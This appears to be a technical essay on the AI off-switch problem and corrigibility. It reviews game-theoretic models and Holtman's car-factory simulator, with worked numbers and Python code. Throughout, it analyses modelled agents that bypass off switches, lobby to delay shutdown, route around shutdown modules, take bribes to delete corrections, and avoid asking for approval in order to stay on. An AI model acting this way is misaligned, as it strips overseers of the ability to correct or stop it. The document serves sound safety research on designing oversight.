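If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 5 − 0.4 × *e* × 5 = 3 − 5*e*, so the robot stops deferring once *e* passes 0.4. If the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.95, acting yields 4.5 and waiting yields 4.75 − 5*e*, so the robot stops deferring once *e* passes 0.05.

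This program repeats the calculation for any confidence *p* and error rate *e*:

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

def best(p, e, cost=0, good=5, bad=-5):
    value = {"act": p * good + (1 - p) * bad,
             "wait": p * (1 - e) * good + (1 - p) * e * bad - cost,
             "off": 0}
    top = max(value.values())
    return [a for a in value if value[a] == top]

for p in (F(1, 5), F(3, 5), F(19, 20), F(1)):
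    print(p, [best(p, e) for e in (F(0), F(1, 20), F(1, 5), F(2, 5), F(1, 2))])
```

| Robot's confidence | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Wait | Wait | Wait, Off | Off | Off |
| 0.6 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Act, Wait | Act |
| 0.95 | Wait | Act, Wait | Act | Act | Act |
| 1 | Act, Wait | Act | Act | Act | Act |

The robot defers when the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it decided alone. Deciding alone, it would be wrong with probability 0.4 at a confidence of 0.6, and with probability 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95.

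The bottom row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot certain of *U* has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a game where the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's utilities from it. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though, because at a confidence of 0.6 and an error rate of 0.5 the robot is quite uncertain and still bypasses the human.

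The robot also waits at higher values of *e* when the bad outcome is worse. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of −5, the robot with a confidence of 0.95 waits as long as *e* is below about 0.34.

A fixed error rate is itself an assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

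where a larger β means a less rational human. They also assume that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For that case, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved an exact threshold: the robot defers if and only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β).

The worked example shows how much the shape of the belief matters. At a confidence of 0.6, *U* has mean 1 and variance 24. A robot with a bell-curve belief of the same mean and variance waits for a human with β up to 12, compared with about 12.3 for the robot in the example. At a confidence of 0.95, the mean is 4.5 and the variance is 4.75. The bell-curve robot then waits up to β = 0.53, and the robot in the example waits up to 1.70. The bell-curve robot's limit is lower because most of the losses it considers possible are small, and a noisy human often misjudges small losses.

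Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less sure of itself, but it may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time, the robot's confidence is only 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot waits and earns 3.75 on average, when acting would have earned 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also don't think every robot should defer to every human. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

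### Costs, other information and other agents

In the original game, waiting carries no penalty. With a rational human, the robot in the worked example will still wait if the penalty is at most 2 units. Parameters are varied in pairs because the losses from penalties and human mistakes add up. The robot still waits if the human errs 20% of the time, or if waiting carries a penalty of 1.5. With both, waiting is worth only 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, while acting is worth 1, so the robot acts.

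*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for the AI when it asks and for the human when they oversee, and gives each some private information. In its version of the off-switch game, the AI has two possible signals, and under the best joint plan it asks after only one of them. Asking after the other would add penalties and might lead the human to stop a good proposal.

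Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, after a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational human.

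Suppose the robot in the worked example can run a test that is wrong with probability *d*. Disabling the switch and following the test yields 3 − 5*d*, so the robot prefers this whenever its test is more accurate than the human. With *d* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.2, it gets 2.5 by disabling the switch and 2 by waiting. Requiring the robot to leave the switch alone during the test doesn't help much, because after a favourable result its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.93 and it bypasses any human who errs more than about 7% of the time.

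Adding other agents can also change the result. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has a stable pattern of choices in which some agent does better by not waiting. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer when alone also defer as a group. Agrawal and colleagues found that this does not hold in several cases where the values don't add up that way.

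For example, two robots like the one in the worked example can both end up acting even though each would wait if it were alone. If the human errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 2 on average to a lone robot and acting is worth 1, so it waits. With a bonus of 4 if both robots act, when one acts, the other's action contributes +9 or −1 instead of +5 or −5. Acting then adds 5 on average and waiting adds 4.24, so the second robot acts as well. Neither robot gains by changing its choice alone.

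### Carey's scenarios

All the robots so far have been right about which values *U* can take. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) drops this assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows.

In Carey's scenarios, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows the value of the risky action and gives orders, from which the AI infers what the human wants. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI reads the −50 as +54. The faulty AI is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but since both are better than 1, it prefers the risky action whatever the human orders.

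Carey then adds a shutdown button, and a series of patches:

| Version | What the faulty AI does when the risky action is bad | Average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | −1.05 |
| A button that the AI may ignore | Ignores it | −1.05 |
| Obedience to the button is hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can take a route around the button | Takes the route | −1.05 |
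| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct AI | 0 |
| The reward instead equals what the AI expects from carrying on, and the route costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the route *gains* 0.01 | Takes the route | −1.05 |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy Carey describes, in which the human orders the safe action and then a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. The other figures are the best the human can get with any strategy.

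In the fourth version, the AI avoids the button because it thinks there is a small chance that the human will press it by mistake. The last two versions use a simple form of utility indifference, and a change of 0.02 in the penalty for taking the route is enough to change whether the human loses.

Carey's 10% is illustrative, so it should be a parameter too. If the AI is faulty with probability *q* and there is no working button, the human's best average result is 1.5 × (1 − *q*) − 24*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 1/17, or about 6%.

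The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the human's reward. A model therefore needs separate parameters for an action's true value and the value the robot has recorded. In the worked example, a sign error that turns −5 into +5 makes the robot regard every press of the off switch as a mistake. It then bypasses any human who ever errs, and gets 1 on average when it expected 5. A milder error also lowers the payoff. If the robot's confidence is 0.95 when it should be 0.6, and the human errs 10% of the time, the robot acts and gets 1 on average, though waiting would have earned 2.5.

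One reply to Carey is that any safety method fails if somebody builds it wrongly. Carey concedes that some part of the system has to work, but disagrees about how much. Deference through uncertainty needs a correct reward function and correct starting beliefs, but a shutdown button is supposed to protect against errors in those parts. Carey would prefer to rely on one small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The AI should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

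That seems the better aim, but it is hard to achieve. In both the fourth and the last versions in the table, the module works perfectly and the AI bypasses it.

Checking the AI's model before trusting it can fail in the same way. In a proposal that Carey discusses, the AI obeys orders for a trial period, checks whether its model would have predicted them, and acts independently only if the predictions were good. Carey imagines an AI that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the orders perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad action.

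### Private information

In a 2025 paper on the partially observable off-switch game, Garber and colleagues gave the robot and the human different information. According to Nayebi's summary of one of their results, telling the human more, or the robot less, can weaken the robot's incentive to wait.

A small example shows how this can happen with a well-meaning robot and a rational human. A robot wants to carry a load across a warehouse. Only the robot knows whether the load is heavy, and only the manager knows whether the floor is weak. All four combinations are equally likely:

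| | Strong floor | Weak floor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | +5 | −5 |
| Light load | +3 | +3 |

If the robot always waits, the manager allows the trip on a strong floor, where it is worth 4 on average, and forbids it on a weak floor, where it is worth −1. The average result is 2. If the robot waits only with heavy loads and bypasses the manager with light ones, the average is 2.75. Of the 36 pairs of policies, only this one scores that high. So the robot resists oversight half the time, although it shares the manager's goals and the manager makes the best possible use of what she knows.

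If the manager knew nothing about the floor, she would allow every trip, and always waiting would earn 1.5, as much as any other policy. When she learns about the floor, the robot gains a reason to bypass her. Taking information away from the robot has the opposite effect in this example, because it would always wait if it didn't know the weight of the load.

Communication also helps. If the robot can say that the load is light and the manager believes it, always waiting earns 2.75 as well. This is only a tie, so any penalty for asking would make always waiting the worse policy.

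### Nayebi's theorems

Some later designs get the AI to defer without relying on uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which runs over many steps, the AI chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. The original off-switch game is the special case with one step, where the human always checks the request and either permits the action or shuts the AI down.

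Nayebi goes further and pays the robot directly for waiting. Nayebi released a first version of the paper in July 2025 and a revised one in November, for a workshop at the AAAI 2026 conference. The table shows how each of the five utility functions, or "heads", scores the robot, with weights that satisfy the single-round theorem's conditions for the worked example:

| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
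| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 23 |
| Switch access | 0 if the robot leaves the switch's chance of working unchanged, down to −1 | 13 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, otherwise −1 | 12 |
| Low impact | 0 if chosen features of the world stay as they would have been, down to −1 | 11 |
| Task | The value of the outcome, from −5 to 5 | 1 |

Write α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> for the weights, *B* for the largest possible task score and *c* for the size of the smallest impact penalty (here 1). Besides decreasing from top to bottom, the weights must satisfy three conditions:

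- α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + ½α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>
- α<sub>3</sub> > ½α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>
- α<sub>4</sub> > (2*B*/*c*)α<sub>5</sub>

These gaps are meant to make the weighted sum behave like a strict order of priority. Switching from acting to waiting adds 46 to the robot's total, and the other heads can subtract at most 34 if the message stays the same. The robot therefore waits regardless of how often the human errs or what either of them knows. This is an advantage over the original game, where the robot stopped deferring at *e* = 0.4.

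The human's mistakes now reduce the value of the outcome. At *e* = 0.5 the robot waits and the human gets 0.5, but the human would have gotten 1 if the robot had acted. Above *e* = 0.6 the result is negative. Nayebi proves separately that the human benefits on average if Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions hold.

The revised version also repairs the July version's test of whether the button works, which could not fail and so made the score meaningless. Nayebi now records in each state whether the agent is on or off, and counts the button as working if waiting and then hearing "off" leads to a state where the agent is off.

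It also makes the theorem's second clause, that the switch-access score is always 0 under an optimal policy, harder to satisfy. Nayebi argued in July that the clause holds because waiting never disables the switch. But the human may approve an action that does. Suppose the proposed action would cut the wire to the switch, and the human approves everything. The robot waits, gets approval and cuts the wire, so its score is −1. The clause therefore needs the further assumption that approved actions leave the switch intact.

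The error bounds cover a robot that has learned its scores imperfectly. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>) × (ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>)

Here ε<sub>model</sub> is the largest error in the learned total, ε<sub>ctrl</sub> is how far the robot's planning falls short of optimal, and the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. For the weights above, these margins are 1, 3 and 1. With perfect planning and a model error of 0.1 on a total that ranges from −64 to 40, the bound is 93%. Larger weights would widen the margins but also magnify any error in the individual heads.

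With many rounds, the theorem holds only if the robot gives very little weight to future rewards, and a small model shows why. Suppose the operators will switch the robot off for good if it asks for approval during today's inspection, but would approve anything in the three rounds after that. The task is worth nothing either way, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot asks today, it earns 23 for deference and then nothing, because it is off. If it does something harmless without asking, it loses 23 now and then earns 23 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 56, by asking in the later rounds. The total is about 33, which is more than 23, so the robot avoids asking today in order to stay on and collect the later rewards for deference.

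The theorem rules this out by requiring each Δ to be larger than 2*B*<sub>max</sub>γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *B*<sub>max</sub> is α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>. Nayebi says in the appendix that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best, and suggests capping the rewards for higher γ. The true limit is lower, because Δ<sub>3</sub> is at most α<sub>4</sub>, and *B*<sub>max</sub> is more than 4α<sub>4</sub> since the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. γ therefore has to be below 1/9, so a reward two rounds away counts for at most about 1% of a reward now.

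Three other multi-round results are weaker than they look:

- The bound on failures grows quickly with the number of rounds. Even at γ = 1/3, ten rounds multiply the error by 29,524.
- Nayebi tracks loss of control with a meter from 0 to 1. After ten rounds without a failure, the theorem says only that the chance of the meter having passed 0.9 is at most 96%.
- The guarantee of benefit to the human requires the task score, in the worst case, to be at least *B*, its highest possible value. It also requires the errors to be zero.

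Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave, and argues that a computer can efficiently check for misbehaviour within a limited number of steps. The check simulates the agent repeatedly and classifies it as safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below ¼. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although the definition of "safe" requires the probability of misbehaviour to be zero.

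### Assumptions to vary in a running version

Neither version of Nayebi's paper reports a simulation. The July abstract described the framework as "implementable", while the revised one calls it a formal solution, and the paper now says that it isn't ready to use on current language models. A first simulation wouldn't need a language model, since a few states and four or five rounds are enough to test most of the assumptions:

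| Assumption | What to vary | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen shutdown always takes effect | The chance that it fails | Whether the agent keeps working after "off" |
| Approved actions leave the switch intact | Let some of them damage it | A switch-access score below 0 |
| The human stops harmful actions | The error rate, from 0 to 1 | The point where the human starts to lose |
| Asking is free | A cost for each request | The point where the task isn't worth doing |
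| True messages don't mislead | Let the agent leave things out | More approvals of harmful actions |
| The weights have large enough gaps | Shrink each gap past its limit | Which head gives way first |
| The learned scores are accurate | Add errors to each head | The failure rate, compared with the bound |
| The future hardly counts | The discount factor, up to 0.99 | Acting without approval to avoid a shutdown |
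| Helpers inherit all five heads | Change one weight in a helper | A helper that doesn't wait |

Under the rules of the multi-round game, a shutdown happens whenever either side chooses one. The requirement in the first row, to shut down on request, is therefore true by definition, and no simulation that keeps those rules can test it.

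## A corrigibility proof developed together with a simulator

Nayebi published theorems without a simulation. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, had earlier developed a simulator, a formal model and a set of proofs together for *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, revised 2020), using problems found in one to correct the others. The paper describes failed attempts, so a reader can tell which errors Holtman found by running the model and which by attempting the proof.

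### The car factory

An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it takes one of five actions:

| Action | Symbol |
|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | `p` |
| Build 10 electric cars | `e` |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later button press | `>` |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier button press | `<` |
| Do nothing | `0` |

The people in this world like petrol cars at first. They gradually discover the disadvantages, and after much deliberation they press a button that tells the agent to stop making petrol cars. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of step 6. A petrol car is worth 2 points before the button is pressed and −2 after, and an electric car is always worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

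The main parameter is lobbying power, the number of steps that one lobbying action moves the press. It jointly represents how clever the agent is, how many loopholes remain in its rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist.

The simulated agent doesn't learn and never makes a mistake. It predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator's physics, and it considers every possible course of action. Holtman calls it "super-intelligent" in this narrow sense. It will find any loophole that increases its utility, as long as the model contains the actions needed to exploit it. When several actions are equally good, the simulator shows all of them. All the runs in the paper take less than two seconds in total on one processor core.

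Without a correction, the agent obeys the button but tries to delay it. In these traces, `#` marks the press:

| Lobbying power | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 1 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 5 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>pppp>pppp` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |

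Each time the agent lobbies, it makes one fewer petrol car and loses 2 points. Each step it delays the button press gains it about 10 points, because ten petrol cars earn 20 points and ten electric cars earn 10. Even weak lobbying gains a full step, because a press due partway through a step happens at the end of that step. With a lobbying power of 5, four lobbying actions keep the button unpressed for the whole run.

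### How the correction works

A designer could try to remove the incentive to lobby by adjusting the rewards. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth exactly 2 points after the press. At 1.5 points it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But the designer would have to know the right number before switching the agent on. If people chose the number when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the number instead.

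Holtman's solution belongs to the family of utility-indifference designs that Armstrong began in 2010. The agent calculates the right compensation itself at the moment of the press. Write *R*<sub>N</sub> for the rewards before the press, *R*<sub>S</sub> for the rewards after it, and *x* for the state of the world when the press happens. The agent then receives a one-off correction:

*f*(*x*) = *V*(*R*<sub>N</sub>, *x*) − *V*(*R*<sub>S</sub>, *x*)

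*V*(*R*<sub>N</sub>, *x*) is what an agent with the old rewards could earn from that moment on, and *V*(*R*<sub>S</sub>, *x*) is what an agent with the new rewards could earn. After a press at the end of step 6, 19 steps remain. With discounting, petrol production under the old rewards would earn about 173 points, and electric production under the new ones earns about 86.5. The correction is therefore about 86.5, which brings the agent's total to 173, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. The agent gains nothing from a later press, and lobbying still loses it 2 points.

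The 2015 design by Soares and colleagues also compensates the agent, but it calculates the compensation from averages over the cases with and without a press. They proved that, before it observes the button, their agent behaves as if it were certain that no press will come, so it arranges presses for the cases that turn out badly. In their coin-toss example, the agent builds an arm to press the button on tails. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

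Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of one school of decision theory, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Holtman's correction uses this kind of reasoning. It takes the world as it is when the button is pressed, swaps the reward function, and calculates forward from there, so it never averages over cases that the agent could have selected.

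A short program reproduces the traces in the table. It leaves out electric cars and idleness before the press, because neither is ever the best choice then:

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F
from functools import lru_cache

def trace(power, corrected, steps=25, discount=F(9, 10)):
    @lru_cache(maxsize=None)
    def best(done, due):
        left = steps - done
        if due <= done:  # the press has happened
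            points = 20 if corrected else 10
            return points * sum(discount**k for k in range(left)), "#" + "e" * left
        if left == 0:
            return 0, ""
        options = []
        for act, points, shift in [("p", 20, 0), ("<", 18, -power), (">", 18, power)]:
            value, rest = best(done + 1, due + shift)
            options.append((points + discount * value, act + rest))
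        return max(options)
    return best(0, F(6))[1]

for power in (F(1, 5), F(1, 2), F(1), F(5)):
    print(power, trace(power, False), trace(power, True))
```

The program spreads the correction over the remaining steps by counting each step as 20 points instead of 10. The total is the same as with a one-off correction.

### A reward function inside the world

In most models of agents, the reward function lies outside the world. Nothing that happens can change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman calls such agents "Platonic". The agent in the 2015 model is Platonic, and Holtman argues that this is partly why Soares and colleagues found that it had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

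In Holtman's model, the state of the world includes the agent's reward function. The agent judges each possible future by its current reward function, but it expects its later self to act on whatever reward function it has then. Changing the function therefore has consequences that the agent can foresee.

In the simulator, the agent gets a chance at step 3 to rewrite the value of an electric car before the press. It is indifferent to a change from 1 point to 1.5, since petrol cars would still be the better choice. It refuses a change to 2 or more, because its later self might then build electric cars too early.

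The agent also protects the rewards that apply after the press. If it rewrote them so that its later self would do nothing after a press, it would earn nothing from electric cars, but the correction would still subtract the 86.5 points that an agent with intact rewards could have earned. Its total would fall from 173 to 86.5, so it leaves them intact. Under the 2015 formula, the subtracted amount would fall by the same amount as the agent's expected reward, so its total would not change.

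The loss still cancels out for helpers, as in the 2015 design, because a helper is part of the outside world *x*. In one run, the agent can build a second assembly line, operated by a helper that makes only petrol cars. A version that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it, and the corrected agent is indifferent between them. Moving the reward function into the world therefore fixes only how the agent treats itself, not how it treats its helpers.

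A large enough bribe can also overcome the agent's protection of its rewards. Holtman adds a "Bribal Cat" that appears just before step 3 and offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches just over 5,000 cars. But a penalty this large makes the agent easy to threaten. Somebody could demand two cars in return for not tampering with its rewards, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat were hardly credible.

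Another creature, the Unstoppable Weasel, chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. No agent can be corrigible in that world, so every theorem about corrigibility needs an assumption that rules the Weasel out.

### What running the model exposed

The corrected agent plans its investments as if nobody will ever press the button, even though it knows exactly when the press will come. In one run, it pauses production at step 6 to install equipment for making more petrol cars, and the press comes before it can use the equipment.

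For the same reason, the corrected agent neglects equipment that it will need later. In another run, its electric-car machinery breaks down at step 10 unless the agent does maintenance at step 3, which means giving up one car. The uncorrected agent does the maintenance, but the corrected agent skips it, obediently switches to electric cars after the press, and stands idle from step 10 onwards.

None of the five desiderata from 2015 rules this out, so Holtman added a sixth: the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators needed for at least minimally successful shutdown behaviour. To satisfy it, Holtman subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent with the after-press rewards could earn fewer than 5 points from the current state, and the agent then does the maintenance. The penalty applies equally in the imagined future without a press, so it gives the agent no reason to move the press.

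This penalty also stops the agent from building the unstoppable assembly line. Holtman tried another remedy, which applies only 90% of the correction. The agent then gives a little weight to what happens after the button press, enough to build the stoppable line, but it also regains a weak incentive to lobby.

Two further problems appeared when Holtman ran the 2015 formula in the factory. The simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, so the formula's average over cases without a press is again zero divided by zero. Holtman substituted zero so that the simulator could continue, and the agent lobbied much as it did without any correction. No other constant would restore the balance.

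Holtman then tried a simplified formula that leaves out the conditions about the press. It works at low lobbying power, but when one lobbying action can move the press by a full step, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. This happens because the formula goes back one step and counts the last action before the press a second time. If that action produced nine petrol cars, they are worth 18 points under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones, so the subtraction yields a 36-point bonus.

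Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect this bonus early. Waiting one more step reduces its value by a tenth, or 3.6 points, while each lobbying action deducts 2 points. Lobbying is worthwhile if one action brings the press forward by a whole step, but not if that takes two actions.

The bonus is a fault of the simplified formula. The model in the 2015 paper has only three time steps, so Holtman had to decide what its "first action" should mean in a run of 25 steps. The undefined average, however, already exists in the original formula for any action that makes a press certain.

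### What attempting the proof exposed

Holtman could not complete the main proof without assuming that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent's computer contains. Holtman then asked whether an agent could itself make this assumption false, and whether it would gain by doing so.

The agent builds a detector that reads the reward function in its own computer, and connects the detector to a machine that sabotages electric-car production. The machine starts only if the detector finds the pure after-press function *R*<sub>S</sub>. The real agent never contains that function, only the full combined function, which gives the same results as *R*<sub>S</sub> after a press. The sabotage therefore never happens in reality.

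The correction calculates *V*(*R*<sub>S</sub>, *x*) for a hypothetical agent that contains *R*<sub>S</sub>, and in that agent's future the machine does start. If the machine stops all production, the subtracted amount falls from 86.5 points to zero, so the actual agent's total after a press rises from 173 to about 259, although the factory makes the same cars. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage".

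Holtman then added the sabotage machine to the simulator as a new action. The agent built the machine and afterwards lobbied for an early press, to collect the gain sooner.

Running the original factory could not have revealed the self-sabotage, because its list of actions contained no detector. The proof showed which action was missing, but the self-sabotage was only a conjecture about a long formula until a simulator run confirmed that the agent would take that action.

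One possible remedy is to shield the agent's computer and surround it with noise generators so that no detector can read the reward function. Holtman found this unsatisfying because an imperfect agent might wrongly believe that it could build a working detector, and that belief would be enough to make it try.

In the better remedy, the imagined agents contain the same combined function as the real agent but act on *R*<sub>N</sub> or *R*<sub>S</sub> from outside the world. The detector then finds the same thing in reality and in both imagined futures, so it has nothing to react to. The proof for this agent no longer needs the assumption. Holtman's final design keeps the real agent's reward function inside the world, so the agent will protect it, and places the imagined agents' functions outside, where the agent cannot exploit them.

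### Testing the simulator

A simulator can also contain errors. Holtman ran the 2015 design mainly to check for them. Soares and colleagues had already worked out how that design fails, so a simulator that didn't reproduce those failures would have an error in it.

For the coin-toss example, Holtman added an action in which the agent builds a small arm and then gambles. The agent makes 20 cars in that step if it wins, but if it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Building the arm uses no resources, and lobbying is switched off.

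| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The middle column shows the predicted failure, in which the agent gambles at any odds. The other columns can be checked by hand. An uncorrected agent that loses also gives up three steps of petrol production, so the gamble is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above about 0.69. Holtman's agent ignores the press and considers only the number of cars, so its threshold is 0.5.

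The test also exposed a weakness in Holtman's design. When the odds are good, the agent builds an arm that may press its button, which violates the third desideratum. Holtman addresses this by ensuring that the agent can take the same gamble without the arm and that building the arm uses up resources, so the agent would leave the arm out.

These tests missed a rounding error that shifted some button presses in the first version of the simulator. For example, with a lobbying power of 0.4, ten lobbying actions should move the press from step 6 to exactly step 10, but adding 0.4 to 6 ten times in ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly more than 10, which would delay the press until the end of step 11. This is probably why the agent in the 2019 trace for that power lobbies from the first step. In the trace from Holtman's next paper, the agent first spends a step building cars normally, as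 it also does when the calculation uses exact fractions. The error didn't affect the proofs, which use no simulated numbers.

### What the equations cover

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all six desiderata, given certain conditions. The support for them varies a good deal:

| Desideratum | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Proved as an equation |
| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | Argument and simulation |
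| 3. No incentive to cause a press | Argument and simulation |
| 4. Helpers and successors obey too | A proof about the agent's own rewards, with argument and simulation for helpers |
| 5. Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Proved as an equation |
| 6. Maintains what it needs after a press | Simulation, with a penalty designed for the purpose |

In the proof of the first desideratum, the agent's reward at the moment of the press is *R*<sub>S</sub> plus the correction. The correction doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the best action is the one that an agent with *R*<sub>S</sub> alone would take. For the fifth, Holtman writes out the agent's expected total reward, as calculated before a press, and replaces the part earned after the press with the equal amount that the old rewards would have earned. The result is the formula for an agent that has only the old rewards (including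 the maintenance penalty).

Both proofs assume that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that it chooses such an action. This assumption excludes the Weasel and any bribe worth taking. Holtman considers some condition of this kind unavoidable, and says that whether it holds in practice depends partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

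The second and third desiderata depend on how disabling or pressing the button affects car production. If doing so lowers production even slightly, the agent does neither. If production stays the same, the agent is indifferent, and if production rises, it will do one or the other. Holtman proposes a design in which disabling the button would take a lot of resources. The agent may use its normal rewards only while it keeps receiving signed messages from a control centre, so people "press" the button by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

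The case for the fourth desideratum is the weakest. The maintenance penalty applies to the helper in the simulation because the helper makes ten petrol cars per step, which more than cancels the agent's electric cars. A small unstoppable helper that made two petrol cars per step would avoid the penalty, because the factory would still earn 6 points per step after a press, which is above the threshold of 5. The penalty also doesn't cover a helper that makes only petrol *engines*, since the rewards count finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent will usually want helpers that it can stop or redirect, because its own plans may change.

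Holtman writes the proofs by hand and omits some steps for the improved agent, including the proof of the fifth desideratum, saying they are similar to earlier ones. Checking the proofs with a proof assistant would require those steps. It would probably also expose a problem in the model, which allows a discount factor of 1 and unlimited time. The two values in the correction could then both be infinite, which would leave their difference undefined. The simulator could not reveal this because every run ends after 25 steps.

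### An agent that meets the list and still lobbies

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the design from a single button to a terminal where people can replace the agent's goals as often as they like. In the original factory, the new agent never lobbies. It also doesn't interfere if people later ask for petrol cars again, even though this may be bad for them.

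The result is different in a second toy world. If the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after people tell it to stop, those people conclude that the terminal is broken, attack the factory and destroy the equipment for petrol cars. The agent can also lobby to delay the attack.

The real agent always obeys the terminal, so the attack never happens. But the agent calculates the correction by imagining a future in which it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. In that future the people do attack, so the old goal is worth less, and the correction is too small to make up for the update. The agent therefore lobbies to delay the update at powers between 0.4 and 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above.

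Holtman added a note to the earlier paper saying that an agent can provably meet all six desiderata and still lobby "for other reasons". The equation for the fifth desideratum already allows this, because it requires the agent to act, before the button press, exactly like one that has only the old rewards. If an agent with only the old rewards has a reason to influence people, so does the corrected one. The proof is valid, but "otherwise pursues its normal goal" includes lobbying whenever lobbying serves that goal.

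Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears at high power. The disappearance seems to depend on a detail of the toy world, where the same power delays both the update and the attack. An agent with high power can hold off the imagined attack with little effort, so the imagined future is nearly as good as normal production. If the agent could delay the update but not the attack, it would be in almost the same position as the uncorrected agent in the first factory, which lobbies at every power above zero.

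The paper calls the agent's indifference to future changes "bureaucratic blindness". Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar-panel subsidies until the day the policy changes, even if everyone there knows the subsidies are failing. This keeps the people who set the policy in control, but it wastes resources. To limit the waste, Holtman suggests penalising the agent for losing the ability to pursue any of a wide range of possible later goals.

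Some waste of this kind may be unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly combine a weak form of indifference to an event, such as its own shutdown, with sensible choices between actions that make the event equally likely. Holtman's agent seems to fail to make such sensible choices. At step 6, the button press is certain whatever the agent does, but it installs petrol equipment, which leads to the worse result.

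### Reception and later work

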